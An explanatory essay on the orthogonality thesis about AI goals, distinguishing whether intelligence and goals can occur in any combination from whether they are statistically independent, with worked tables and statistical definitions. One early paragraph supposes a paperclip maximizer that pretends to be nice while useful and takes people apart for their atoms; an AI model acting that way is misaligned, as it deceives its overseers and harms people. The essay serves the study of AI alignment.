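# Intelligence and Goals: Possible in Any Combination, or Statistically Independent?

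## What the orthogonality thesis says and why it can be read two ways

The orthogonality thesis in the philosophy of artificial intelligence is, roughly, the claim that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. A machine that plans far better than any human might still pursue a goal that a human would find pointless or appalling. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and people who warn about the dangers of advanced AI have relied on the thesis ever since.

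Bostrom stated the thesis in two sentences: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary ..." The phrase "more or less" allows for odd cases, such as an agent that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, quotes the shorter version from Bostrom's book of that year. That version keeps the word "orthogonal" and the whole second sentence but drops the axes and the phrase "possible agents", which was the clearest sign that the thesis was about what could exist.

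### Intelligence, final goals and agents

Bostrom uses "intelligence" more narrowly than most people do, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whether or not the ends are good. Danaher explains this choice by comparing philosophers with economists. Philosophers sometimes call a person irrational for wanting above all to count the blades of grass in the world. Economists generally don't judge the aim, only whether the person's preferences are consistent and whether the person acts on them. Bostrom's definition is closer to the economists' view, but it also includes great skill at getting what one wants.

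Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man might still be a superb planner, which would make him intelligent in the sense used in the thesis.

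Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the idea, has a good reply to the possible complaint that this wins the argument by definition. If a system can build a structure that captures the energy of a whole star, refusing to call it intelligent doesn't change what it can do. People who worry about powerful machines are worried about what those machines can do, not whether they count as intelligent.

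A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Arbital illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. People would take up the work and learn to do it well without special difficulty, but their final goal would be the wealth, or whatever it buys. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions as the human workers: how many paperclips would a given plan yield, and which plan would yield the most?

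This second agent is the paperclip maximizer, the standard example in the literature. In Bostrom's version, its only fundamental goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in its future lightcone, the region of space and time that its actions can reach. He also describes a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and one that calculates decimals of pi forever. An agent with a simple goal can still have a complex mind. As Arbital points out, the maximizer would do scientific research if that led to more paperclips, and would pretend to be nice for as long as that helped. If it took people apart for their atoms, it would do so because the atoms were useful, not out of malice.

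An "agent" here is any system that chooses its actions for the results they will bring about, such as a person, an animal or a program. It does not need an inner life. Bostrom allows for systems so alien that they have nothing clearly like a human belief or desire, as long as something in their construction steers them towards a goal.

### The belief that the thesis was meant to correct

Bostrom concludes that we cannot simply assume a superintelligence (a mind far beyond the human level) will share any of the values people tend to associate with great intellect. His list includes scientific curiosity, concern for others, indifference to possessions, a taste for refined culture, and humility. According to Danaher, people commonly expect wisdom and benevolence to come with intelligence because that is how we like to think of intelligent humans.

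He blames the assumption on a habit of measuring all minds by the human scale. Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem very different to us, yet their brains are nearly identical, and their minds are close together in the space of all possible minds. He also borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist seems to have treated attractiveness as a property of the woman that any creature would notice, without considering what a giant insect would find attractive. Someone who expects a superintelligent machine to see the appeal of kindness may be making the same mistake.

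Danaher calls a more careful version of this belief the motivating belief objection. If there are moral facts, if nobody can believe them without being moved to act on them, and if more intelligent agents hold more true beliefs, then a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to know what is right and do it. Bostrom replies that, on the narrow definition of intelligence, a machine could reason perfectly about means and ends and still lack some further faculty needed to grasp moral facts. Danaher has some sympathy with the objection, but he thinks its premises are uncertain enough that, given the stakes, people should for now proceed as if the orthogonality thesis were true. That seems a fair judgement about what to do, though it leaves open whether the objection is right.

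The thesis also contradicts some pessimistic views. Arbital uses the word "inevitablist" for any view on which every AI ends up with the same goal whatever its makers do, and one of its examples is the view that every AI will ultimately care only about its own survival. If the thesis is true, that view is as wrong as the view that every AI will come to value all sapient life. Arbital uses the thesis as a premise in arguing that people can build a nice AI, but that they can also fail, in which case the AI will not correct the mistake by itself. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that designers must give the system good goals, since these "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter".

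### Possible together, or unrelated?

One natural way to read Bostrom's words is as a claim about what is possible. On this co-possibility reading, more or less every pairing of a level of intelligence with a final goal is possible, whether or not it ever occurs. That is enough to refute the belief that every sufficiently intelligent machine must be good, because a single possible counterexample refutes it, even if no such machine exists or is likely to exist. Arbital states the thesis in this form, as the claim that "there exists at least one possible agent such that…", where the possible agents include every design there could be. The entry adds that this has no bearing on whether any researcher would want to build a paperclip maximizer or a nice AI.

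Many people instead take the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals are unrelated. On this independence reading, within a stated population of agents, knowing how intelligent an agent is doesn't help you predict its final goal. A population here is the set of agents, actual or expected, that the speaker has in mind, with the weight given to each. The word "orthogonal" encourages this reading because statisticians use it for uncorrelated quantities.

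Summaries of the thesis often treat the two readings as one. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) presents it as the view that intelligence and final goals are "independent variables", then explains this by saying that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. Pablo, in *Orthogonality thesis*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, first says that intelligence and motivation are "not mutually interdependent", then that an agent could in principle combine any ability with any goals. In both, the second statement reads as a restatement of the first, but it is a different and much weaker claim.

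Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, finds the words "could in principle" too loose. Perhaps an agent exists, in the mathematical sense, for every combination of intelligence level and goal, and yet "some combinations are much more natural and statistically likely than others". *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) addresses a different looseness, in the words "can freely vary". It separates a strong thesis, on which nearly every pairing can persist in any environment, from a weak one, on which each pairing can persist in at least some environment. The distinction is useful, but both versions are about what is possible, so one could accept the strong one without knowing how often any pairing occurs.

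### Height and shoe size

Height and shoe size show how the two readings differ. More or less any adult height can go with more or less any shoe size, if the claim is only that such combinations are possible. A short man may have long feet, or may wear shoes that are too big for him. *Height Estimation from Foot and Shoeprint Length* (Giles and Vallandigham, 1991) reports a man 179 cm tall whose sneaker was 6.7 cm longer than his foot. It also notes that people with wide feet buy long shoes on purpose, because the cheaper brands do not come in generous widths.

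The claim is badly wrong if it means that height and foot length are independent. Giles and Vallandigham wanted to help the police estimate a suspect's height from a shoeprint, which can only work if the two are related. They used US Army measurements of 6,682 men and 1,330 women. The correlation between height and foot length was 0.678 for the men and 0.693 for the women, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one in which both rise together. Guessing the average height for every man in the sample gives a typical error of about 6.6 cm, which falls to about 4.9 cm if the guess is based on his foot length.

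Shoe size is a rougher guide to height than foot length, since makers and fits vary. Among 27 soldiers whom professionals had fitted with the same size of combat boot, the feet differed by as much as 2 cm. Even so, Giles and Vallandigham's best estimate of height is 165.4 cm for a man in a US size 6 shoe and 182.9 cm for a man in a size 12.

A detective who finds a size 12 print should therefore look for a tall man first, but should not rule out a short man, because a short man could wear size 12 shoes. Concluding that the print is no clue to height, just because any height can go with any shoe size, would throw away good evidence. But a detective who took the correlation to rule out short men might let the culprit go.

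The strength of the connection also depends on the population. *Sexual dimorphism in Homo erectus inferred from 1.5 Ma footprints near Ileret* reports that foot length accounts for about 75% of the variation in stature among the gorillas in its sample but only 21% among the chimpanzees. It therefore makes little sense to ask how well foot length predicts height without specifying a population. The independence reading is incomplete for the same reason. Intelligence and goals might be closely related among humans and loosely related among the AI systems that companies will build over the next decade, or the reverse. The co-possibility reading needs no population because it is about which combinations are possible, not how common they are.

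### What hangs on the difference

If the co-possibility reading is correct, a machine's intelligence does not guarantee that it will behave well. Under the independence reading, knowing how intelligent an agent is would not help predict its goals within the population being considered. Neither claim alone is enough to determine how likely a dangerous AI is. People have nonetheless drawn conclusions about likelihood from the thesis. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes advocates of AI safety for sliding from the defensible claim that unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that one should expect "almost no relationship, if any, between intelligence and motivations". It partly blames misleading language in the founding papers.

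The two readings also require different evidence. A finding that more intelligent people are on the whole kinder would be evidence against independence among people, but not against co-possibility. A single working paperclip maximizer would prove that one startling pairing is possible, but would be almost no evidence about what intelligence predicts. Refuting the co-possibility reading requires an argument that some large class of pairings cannot exist, and the motivating belief objection is an attempt at one.

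Critics still attack different versions of the thesis. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post of April 2026, separates logical possibility from empirical reality. It argues that among agents that arise, compete and improve themselves in rich environments, goals that favour intelligence itself have a systematic advantage. This could be true of those agents even if every combination of intelligence and goals is possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because it assumes "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, an assumption the paper calls the orthogonality thesis. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values from the start, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That is a good reason to expect intelligence and goals to be connected in animals, but it doesn't show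 that nobody could build a paperclip maximizer.

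## Free combination, independence and correlation defined

The word "independent" has two technical meanings in statistics, and people describing the orthogonality thesis could mean either. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) calls intelligence and final goals "logically independent" in the co-possibility sense, explaining that an arbitrarily intelligent system can have arbitrary goals "without contradiction". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) calls them "largely independent", which is more ambiguous. It could mean that nearly every pairing is possible, or that intelligence and goals are only weakly connected among the machines people will build.

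### Free combination

Let I be the set of levels of intelligence and G the set of final goals. Their product, written I × G, is the set of all pairs (i, g) of one level and one goal. For example, three levels and four goals make twelve pairs. On the co-possibility reading, more or less every pair in I × G is possible.

Statisticians call the analogous property "variation independence". They mostly apply it to parameters, the numbers that describe a distribution, such as its average or spread. In *Marginal Models*, Rudas and Bergsma (2023) call two parameters variation independent if any possible value of one "can be combined with any otherwise possible value of the other". *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence* (2023) traces the idea to a 1978 book by the statistician Ole Barndorff-Nielsen. In that paper's description, fixing one parameter places no new "logical constraints"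 on the range of the other.

In an invented medical trial from Rudas and Bergsma, the total number of good outcomes limits the difference that the trial can show between treated and untreated patients, so those two quantities do not combine freely. Among the men, 20 out of 100 did well with the treatment and 10 out of 100 without it, a difference of 0.1. Only 30 men did well in all, so the difference could not have been more than 0.3, even if all 30 had been treated. Among the women, the figures were 60 and 40 out of 100, a difference of 0.2. Since 100 women did well, their difference could have been as high as 1. The treatment seems to work twice as well for women when the differences are compared directly, but the men got a third of their largest possible effect and the women got a fifth of theirs.

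*Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (Constantinou and Dawid, 2017) defines variation independence for any two functions on any set, not just for parameters, and without using probabilities. The set could therefore be all possible agents, with one function giving each agent's level of intelligence and the other its final goal. Intelligence and goals are variation independent if the possible agents at every level of intelligence have the same range of final goals.

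Variation independence differs from Bostrom's thesis in two small ways. First, a goal that no agent could have would be missing from every list, so it would not count against variation independence, but too many such goals would falsify Bostrom's claim that intelligence can go with more or less any goal. Second, strict variation independence fails if a single pair is missing, whereas Bostrom's "more or less" allows exceptions such as the agent that wants to be stupid. It is unclear how many exceptions are too many, because there are infinitely many goals and no obvious way to weight the possible minds.

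### Independence in a population

The independence reading needs probabilities, and so it needs a population. Write P(i) for the share of agents at level i, P(g) for the share with goal g, and P(i, g) for the share with both. Intelligence and goals are independent in that population if, for every pair,

P(i, g) = P(i)P(g).

*Distributions of Two Discrete Random Variables*, a lesson from a Penn State statistics course, uses the standard illustration of a pair of dice, here one red and one black with four sides each. Each number has a 1/4 chance on its own die, and each of the 16 combinations has a 1/16 chance, which is 1/4 times 1/4.

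Dividing both sides of the formula by P(i) gives P(g | i) = P(g), where P(g | i) is the share of agents at level i that have goal g. This share is the same at every level, so knowing an agent's intelligence does not help you guess its goal.

The formula treats intelligence and goals alike, so learning an agent's goal also does not help you guess its intelligence. If you met an agent that counted blades of grass for its own sake, you would have no reason to raise or lower your estimate of its intelligence. Anyone who would change their estimate doubts that independence holds in the population they have in mind.

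Now take an imaginary population of 100 agents, half of them highly intelligent, whose goals are either benign or something else.

| Table A | Benign goal | Other goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High intelligence | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Low intelligence | 5 | 45 | 50 |

All four pairings occur, so all four are possible. But an agent's chance of having a benign goal is 0.9 (45/50) if it is highly intelligent and 0.1 (5/50) if it is not. Intelligence is therefore a very good clue to an agent's goal in this population, though not a guarantee. If intelligence and goals were independent, the same totals would give the following.

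| Table B | Benign goal | Other goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High intelligence | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Low intelligence | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Each cell holds a quarter of the agents, which is one half times one half, and the chance of a benign goal is 0.5 at both levels.

Intelligence and goals can be independent even if the table's cells are unequal. If both rows had 45 benign agents and 5 others, the chance of a benign goal would be 0.9 at both levels of intelligence, so knowing an agent's intelligence would again not help predict its goal. This would change the base rate, which is the share of all agents that have a given kind of goal. Independence doesn't determine the base rate, so someone who believes intelligence and goals will be independent in future machines could expect nearly all of the most intelligent machines to be benign, or nearly none.

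It makes sense that both properties are called "independence", because in each case learning one thing leaves something about the other unchanged. Variation independence leaves the list of possible values unchanged, while probabilistic independence leaves the probability of each value unchanged. Dawid (2001), in *Some variations on variation independence*, describes variation independence as a kind of "irrelevance", and Constantinou and Dawid argue that probabilistic independence rests on the same intuition and obeys many of the same rules. Someone who learns that an agent in Table A is highly intelligent cannot rule out any goal, but the odds of a benign goal change from 1:1 to 9:1.

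### Correlation

To calculate the correlation for Table A, we score high intelligence as 1 and low as 0, and a benign goal as 1 and any other as 0. The product of an agent's two scores is 1 only for the 45 agents that are both intelligent and benign, so the average product is 0.45. Subtracting the product of the two separate averages, 0.5 × 0.5, gives the covariance, 0.2. Dividing this by the product of the two standard deviations, which are also 0.5 each, gives a correlation of 0.8. The same steps give 0 for Table B.

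A correlation of 0.8 is higher than the one between height and foot length, yet every pairing is still possible. If Table A had one agent in each of the rare cells and 49 in each of the others, the correlation would be 0.96. In a larger population, it could be as close to 1 as you like with at least one agent still in every cell.

A correlation of zero is also easy to misread. Table C has 90 agents at three levels of intelligence, and each agent has a benevolence score of 0 or 1.

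| Table C | Benevolence 0 | Benevolence 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low intelligence | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Middle intelligence | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| High intelligence | 30 | 0 | 30 |

If the intelligence levels are scored −1, 0 and 1, every agent has a zero for either its level or its benevolence, so the average product is 0. The average level is also 0, so the covariance and correlation are both 0. Benevolence rises from low to middle intelligence and falls by the same amount from middle to high, so the best-fitting straight line is flat. But intelligence perfectly predicts benevolence in this population, and three of the six pairings never occur. *Bivariate Distributions*, a chapter of an online statistics text, uses the same pattern upside down, with three equally likely points at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 1), to show that zero correlation does not prove independence.

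Even the zero correlation in Table C depends on the scoring, which counts the step from low to middle intelligence as equal to the step from middle to high. If the three levels were scored 1, 2 and 10 instead, perhaps because the most intelligent agents were far ahead of the rest, the correlation for the same agents would be about −0.41.

Zero correlation does amount to independence in some cases. One is a table with two rows and two columns, like A and B. The covariance in such a table is P(high, benign) minus P(high)P(benign). If it is zero, that cell obeys the independence formula, and because the row and column totals are fixed, the other three cells must obey it too. *Towards a universal representation of statistical dependence* gives another case, in which the two quantities together follow a Gaussian distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. Nobody has shown that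 intelligence and goals follow such a distribution, and it is hard to see what that would even mean for goals.

### What follows from what

Independence implies co-possibility only if we also assume that every level in I and every goal in G has a probability above zero in the population. If intelligence and goals are independent there, P(i, g) is the product of two numbers above zero for any pair. It is therefore above zero as well, so every pairing is possible. If intelligence varies continuously, any exact level may have probability zero, but the same argument works for ranges of levels.

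The probabilities in this proof have to be real frequencies or chances. If they only express someone's uncertainty, a pairing can have a probability above zero just because that person has not noticed that it is impossible.

Without the condition, the implication fails. If no agent in the population has goal g, then P(g) and P(i, g) are both zero, and the formula becomes 0 = P(i) × 0, which is true at every level of intelligence, whatever the facts about g. If intelligence and goals turned out to be independent among living people, none of whom wants paperclips above all else, that would be no evidence either way about whether a genius could have that goal.

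Intelligence and goals can be statistically independent even when they cannot be freely combined. Suppose the laws of nature allowed only one final goal, so that every agent had it, whatever its intelligence. Knowing an agent's intelligence would then not help to predict its goal, because the goal would be the same at every level of intelligence. Independence would hold in every population, yet the co-possibility reading would be about as false as it could be. The orthogonality thesis is supposed to contradict this inevitablist view, but it would not if it meant only that intelligence and goals are statistically independent.

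In the other direction, co-possibility does not imply independence, except in the trivial case of a single level or a single goal. Tables A and B prove this, because the same four pairings are possible in both populations but intelligence and goals are independent only in B. Every pairing can be possible whatever share of the population each one has. An argument from co-possibility to independence therefore needs a further premise about how common the pairings are.

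Statisticians draw the same distinction. In a Bayesian analysis, the unknown parameters have probabilities. Byrne and Dawid (2012), in *Retrospective-prospective symmetry in the likelihood and Bayesian analysis of case-control studies*, need certain parameters to be probabilistically independent, and they note that variation independence among the values that the probabilities cover is necessary for this but not sufficient. Constantinou and Dawid likewise call independence of two parameters "a much stronger property than variation independence". Independence is also the stronger property for intelligence and goals, on the condition already given that every level of intelligence and every goal has some probability.

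One impossible pairing is therefore enough to refute independence in any population where the level and the goal both occur. Penn State gives an example with two quantities that can each be 1 or 2. The pairs (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2) have probabilities of 1/13, 4/13 and 8/13, and (2, 1) never happens. If the quantities were independent, (2, 1) would have a probability of 8/13 × 1/13, or 8/169, so they are dependent. *A Simple Necessary Condition For Independence of Real-Valued Random Variables* (Draper, Guo and colleagues, 2021) turns this reasoning into a general test, which can show dependence from the set of values that occur together, without calculating their separate probabilities. Passing the test does not prove independence, since quantities for which every combination occurs "may or may not be independent", as Penn State warns its students.

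An impossible pairing may introduce very little dependence. If one agent in a hundred has a certain level of intelligence and one in a hundred has a certain goal, independence implies that about one in 10,000 has both. Proving that this pairing cannot exist would refute strict independence, but a forecaster could still use independence as an approximation and rarely notice the difference.

Exact independence is a strange thing to claim about a finite group of agents. Suppose that exactly one of 100 agents wants to count grains of sand. If we know that an agent has this goal, we know which agent it is, and therefore how intelligent it is. So unless all 100 are equally intelligent, intelligence and goals are not exactly independent in this group. A sensible independence claim is therefore either approximate or about the process that produces the agents.

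Independence implies zero correlation, provided that both quantities have scores that vary, but Table C shows that zero correlation implies neither independence nor co-possibility. Finding no correlation between intelligence and benevolence is therefore not enough to establish the orthogonality thesis, whether the thesis is read as a claim about co-possibility or about independence.

### Goals have no natural order

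Intelligence comes at least roughly in degrees, but final goals don't. No natural scale puts wanting paperclips above or below wanting the digits of pi, so any numbers assigned to these goals are arbitrary, and so is any correlation calculated from them.

In a hypothetical group of 100 agents, 50 have low intelligence, of which 25 want paperclips and 25 want digits of pi. The other 50 have high intelligence and all want to count sand. The correlation between intelligence and goals in this group depends entirely on which number is assigned to each goal.

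| Goals scored 1, 2 and 3, in this order | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Paperclips, sand, pi | 0 |
| Sand, paperclips, pi | −0.90 |
| Paperclips, pi, sand | 0.90 |

One remedy, suggested in the appendix of the Effective Altruism Forum post that criticized AI safety advocates for shifting between the two readings, is to pick one system of values, such as concern for human welfare, and score every goal by how far it agrees with those values. The correlation between intelligence and that score is then meaningful, but it depends on the values chosen. Someone who also cared about animals might get a different figure from the same agents. Scoring also loses detail, because two agents with the same low score may want entirely different things.

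Another remedy is to treat the goals as labels and ask only whether the mix of labels changes with intelligence. Constantinou and Dawid give a result that connects this with correlation. Two quantities are independent exactly when, for every way of scoring their values within fixed limits, the average product of the scores equals the product of their averages. This means the covariance must be zero under every such scoring, not just the one the researcher chose. Table C fails this test because the correlation is 1 when the middle level scores 1 and the other two score 0.

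Some measures need no scoring, which helps because nobody can try every scoring by hand. One that suits small tables is the odds ratio. In Table A the odds of a benign goal are 9 to 1 among the intelligent and 1 to 9 among the rest, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 81. In Table B the odds are even at both levels, so the ratio is 1. Byrne and Dawid prove that, when every combination has a nonzero probability, two quantities are independent if and only if all such ratios are 1. The odds ratio also solves the puzzle of the medical trial. It is 2.25 for both men and women, so by this measure the treatment works equally well for both. The odds ratio is awkward to use for goals, because a table with many goals has many odds ratios, and empty cells like those in Table C lead to division by zero.

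Mutual information puts the whole connection into a single number. For each pair that occurs, divide P(i, g) by P(i)P(g), which is the share that independence would give it, and take the logarithm to base 2. Then average the results over the population:

mutual information = Σ P(i, g) log₂ [P(i, g) / (P(i)P(g))]

If intelligence and goals are independent, every ratio is 1, so every logarithm is 0 and the total is 0. Otherwise the total is above zero. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a fair coin toss. The total for Table A is about 0.53 bits, roughly half of the one bit needed to settle whether an agent's goal is benign. The total for Table B is 0. Table C has a correlation of zero, but its total is about 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty about benevolence. The total for the population with the sand counters is exactly one bit, whatever order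 the goals are in.

The result depends on how finely one sorts the goals. If each of 100 agents had a slightly different goal and each goal had its own label, mutual information would be as high as possible only because the labels were too fine. Labels can also be too coarse. Suppose that half of the agents at each level of intelligence are benign, but that the intelligent ones among the rest all want paperclips and the unintelligent ones all want digits of pi. Intelligence is then independent of whether a goal is benign, but not of the goal itself. If intelligence is independent of the full goal, however, it is also independent of anything that the goal determines, by a rule that Constantinou and Dawid list among the basic properties of independence. People who worry about dangerous AI mostly need to know whether intelligence helps to predict if a goal is benign, so evidence that it helps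 to predict which odd goal an agent has may not matter much to them.

### Correlation and convergence

Convergence is the claim that final goals become more alike as intelligence rises. The same forum post, from 2022, distinguishes it from correlation. It defines correlation as an agent's general intelligence predicting its motivations, and convergence as an agent's motivations being more predictable the more intelligent it is. Because the post uses "correlation" for any predictive connection, Table C would count as a case of correlation, even though its correlation coefficient is zero.

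The difference shows up if we pick two agents at random from the same level of intelligence and ask whether they have the same goal. Suppose first that "other" in Table A stands for one particular goal, say making paperclips. The chance that the two agents agree is then the same at both levels, about 82%. Intelligence predicts goals very well here, but the intelligent agents are no more alike than the others, so there is correlation without convergence. Now suppose that the figures in Table A stay the same, but every agent in the "other" column has a goal no other agent has. The chance of agreement is then about 81% among the intelligent and less than 1% among the rest, which is strong convergence.

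Convergence can also occur without statistical correlation. Suppose half the agents of low intelligence score 0 for benevolence and half score 10, while all those of high intelligence score 5. The scores converge completely at high intelligence, but the correlation is zero because the average is the same at both levels.

Any convergence rules out independence, because under independence the mix of goals is the same at every level of intelligence, so agents are equally alike at every level. Convergence doesn't necessarily rule out co-possibility. Agreement among 81% of pairs of agents still allows many exceptions. Other goals would be impossible above some level of intelligence only if every agent above that level had to have the same goal.

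Convergence would not necessarily be good for humans. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts that if competing agents tend towards one ultimate goal, it will be "neither human morality nor paperclips" but the improvement of intelligence itself. The post offers no guarantee that humans could live with the result.

The reverse pattern, in which goals become less alike as intelligence rises, gets less attention. The 2022 post sets it aside on the grounds that universally benevolent ostriches would not help us much if superintelligences had vastly diverse goals. One reader replied that the pattern would matter a good deal, since it would make AI harder to align with human purposes as it became more intelligent. This seems right, because if goals diverge in this way, the good behaviour of weaker systems is a poor guide to the goals of stronger ones.

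## What the picture of orthogonal axes does and does not imply

Bostrom's phrase "orthogonal axes" suggests a graph with intelligence on the horizontal axis and final goals on the vertical axis, where each agent is a point. A brilliant paperclip maximizer would be far to the right, at the height assigned to its goal. Goals have no natural order, so their order on the axis is arbitrary, but any order gives each combination of intelligence and goal its own point.

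Axes like these meet at a right angle whatever one plots on them. If one plotted the US Army's measurements of height and foot length on perpendicular axes, the points would still form an upward-sloping cloud. A tutorial from the statistics software company JMP plots three experiments on the same two axes. Each experiment has two factors that can be low, middle or high. The first tests all nine combinations, and the correlation between the factors is zero. The second leaves out the two combinations that pair low with high, which raises the correlation to 0.5 (scoring the levels −1, 0 and 1). The third tests only the three combinations in which the levels match, so the correlation is 1.

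The graph doesn't even show which agents are possible. A graph of people's ages against the lengths of their marriages would include a point for a 20-year-old who has been married for 40 years, though no such person could exist. The axes show only which pairs of values we can write down. The claim that an agent could exist at more or less every point needs a separate argument.

The axes could cross at 60 degrees instead of at a right angle, and each pair of an intelligence level and a goal would still mark exactly one point. The axes only have to run in different directions, which mathematicians call linear independence. Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *Orthogonal vectors and vector spaces* explains that perpendicular vectors are only one kind of linearly independent vectors.

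### Geometry and statistics

A vector is a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Two vectors are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. The inner product is what you get when you multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. An example from Brown University's teaching material on linear algebra is (1, 2, 3) and (−4, −1, 2), whose inner product is −4 − 2 + 6 = 0.

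Statisticians use the same definition, but they apply it to vectors of data rather than to the axes of a scatter plot. Statistics By Jim, a teaching website, treats each vector as a variable. The intelligence scores of three agents would make one arrow and their benevolence scores another, in a space with one dimension for each agent. *The Geometry of the General Linear Model* (Jacobson, 2011) explains elementary statistics through two complementary geometric interpretations of data. A scatter plot uses the variables as axes and the agents as points, whereas the picture with arrows uses the agents as axes, and the angle between the variables depends on the data.

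Even this angle can mislead. Suppose Brown University's vector (1, 2, 3) gives the intelligence of three agents and (−4, −1, 2) gives their benevolence. The arrows are at right angles, yet each extra point of intelligence comes with exactly three extra points of benevolence, so the correlation is 1. Centring the scores, by subtracting each trait's average from its scores, fixes the problem. Intelligence becomes (−1, 0, 1), benevolence becomes (−3, 0, 3), and the arrows point the same way.

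The correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their centred arrows, so centred variables are orthogonal exactly when they are uncorrelated. The University of São Paulo's *Orthogonal Functions and Transforms* defines two variables as orthogonal if their average product is zero, which is the same as having zero covariance if either variable has an average of zero. Men's height and foot length have a correlation of 0.678, so the angle between their centred arrows is about 47 degrees, although the axes of the scatter plot remain at 90 degrees.

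The geometric meaning of "orthogonal" favours neither reading of the orthogonality thesis. The statistical meaning fits the independence reading better, because it concerns how two quantities vary together in a population. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* uses the word in roughly this way when it says that scientists' intelligence and ethics seem "orthogonal", meaning that they vary independently "to some extent". But statistical orthogonality is weaker than independence, as Table C showed.

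### Computing

Programmers call features orthogonal when they combine freely. Van Wijngaarden, Mailloux and colleagues made this one of the design principles of the programming language Algol 68. Their *Revised Report on the Algorithmic Language ALGOL 68* explains that they kept the number of basic concepts small and applied them "orthogonally" to get the most expressive power. For example, a routine (a piece of program that carries out a task) is a value in Algol 68, so a programmer can handle it like any other value, though some restrictions remain on where a program may use it.

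"Orthogonal" has a similar meaning for processors. Each instruction names an operation, a register (a small store inside the processor) and an addressing mode (a way of locating the data). The entry *orthogonal instruction set* in FOLDOC, an online dictionary of computing, defines an instruction set as orthogonal if programmers can choose all three independently. On some early Intel chips, by contrast, certain instructions worked only with certain registers. The entry allows for exceptions with the words "all (or most)", much as Bostrom does with "more or less".

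The computing sense of "orthogonal" best fits the co-possibility reading, that intelligence and goals can occur in any combination. An orthogonal instruction set lets any operation use any register, even if programmers nearly always use the same register for addition. Operations and registers might therefore be strongly correlated in real programs, but the instruction set would still be orthogonal.

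Programmers also use the word more loosely. The Jargon File, a glossary of their slang, lists "irrelevant to" as an occasional meaning of *orthogonal*, as when someone apologizes for a remark that "may be orthogonal to the discussion". A reader who knows only this use will probably take the thesis to mean that intelligence has nothing to do with goals.

### Experiments

In an orthogonal experiment, the researcher tests every combination of two factors equally often. A small trial with plants might look like this.

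| Plant | Water | Fertilizer | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low |
| 2 | Low | High | High |
| 3 | High | Low | High |
| 4 | High | High | Low |

For any two of the three factors, each of the four combinations of low and high occurs once. *Orthogonal Arrays (2025)*, a review of such designs, gives the general definition. A table with N rows and entries from s levels is an orthogonal array of strength t and index λ if, in every set of t columns, each possible combination of levels occurs in exactly λ rows. Therefore, N = λsᵗ. The plant trial has two levels, a strength of 2 and an index of 1, so it needs 1 × 2² = 4 rows.

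If intelligence and goals were two factors in an experiment like this, both readings would be true of the agents in it. Every pairing would occur, and the mix of goals would be the same at every level of intelligence. But that would be only because the researcher chose how many agents to put in each group. An AI company could train equal numbers of strong and weak models to pursue each of several goals, but the independence among them would not be evidence about the models that companies sell.

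Two independent factors can also become dependent once you know a third. In the plant trial, knowing only how much water a plant got doesn't help you predict its fertilizer, but knowing both its water and light levels lets you work out the fertilizer exactly. Similarly, an agent's intelligence might help you predict its goal only once you know which company built it. Large designs leave far more combinations untested. One array listed in Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* covers 20 factors in 72 runs, out of about 26 billion possible combinations.

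Some textbook definitions of orthogonality don't require equal numbers in each cell. University of Southampton's *Orthogonality*, a page based on a textbook by Doncaster and Davey, calls two crossed categorical factors orthogonal by design if researchers measure each level of one at every level of the other. For two numerical variables, it requires a correlation of zero. In Table A, the earlier population, 45 of 50 intelligent agents were benign and 45 of 50 unintelligent agents were not. Taken literally, the first test would count this population as orthogonal, because all four cells contain agents. The second would not, because the correlation is 0.8. Lancaster University's *Orthogonality* requires equal numbers of cases in each cell, so Table A would fail that test too. Whether these 100 agents count as orthogonal therefore depends on the definition used.

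### A graph with regions missing

Critics of Bostrom's picture have proposed alternatives. Lincoln Cannon's *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* (2015) keeps the graph but rules out part of it. Cannon argues that a simple mind cannot have a goal too complex for it to store or process. An animal that cannot do mathematics, for example, will not want elegant proofs. Complex minds can have simple or complex goals. Bostrom allows for much the same exception, but Cannon thinks it is large enough that the name of the thesis should reflect it.

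In this picture, not all pairings are possible, so intelligence and goals cannot be strictly independent in any population that includes both simple minds and complex goals. Suppose that intelligence and complexity of goals each have three levels, that no agent's goal is more complex than its intelligence allows, and that equal numbers of agents have each of the six remaining pairings. The correlation between intelligence and complexity is then 0.5. But a complex goal need not be a kind one, so this correlation would not make a highly intelligent agent any safer.

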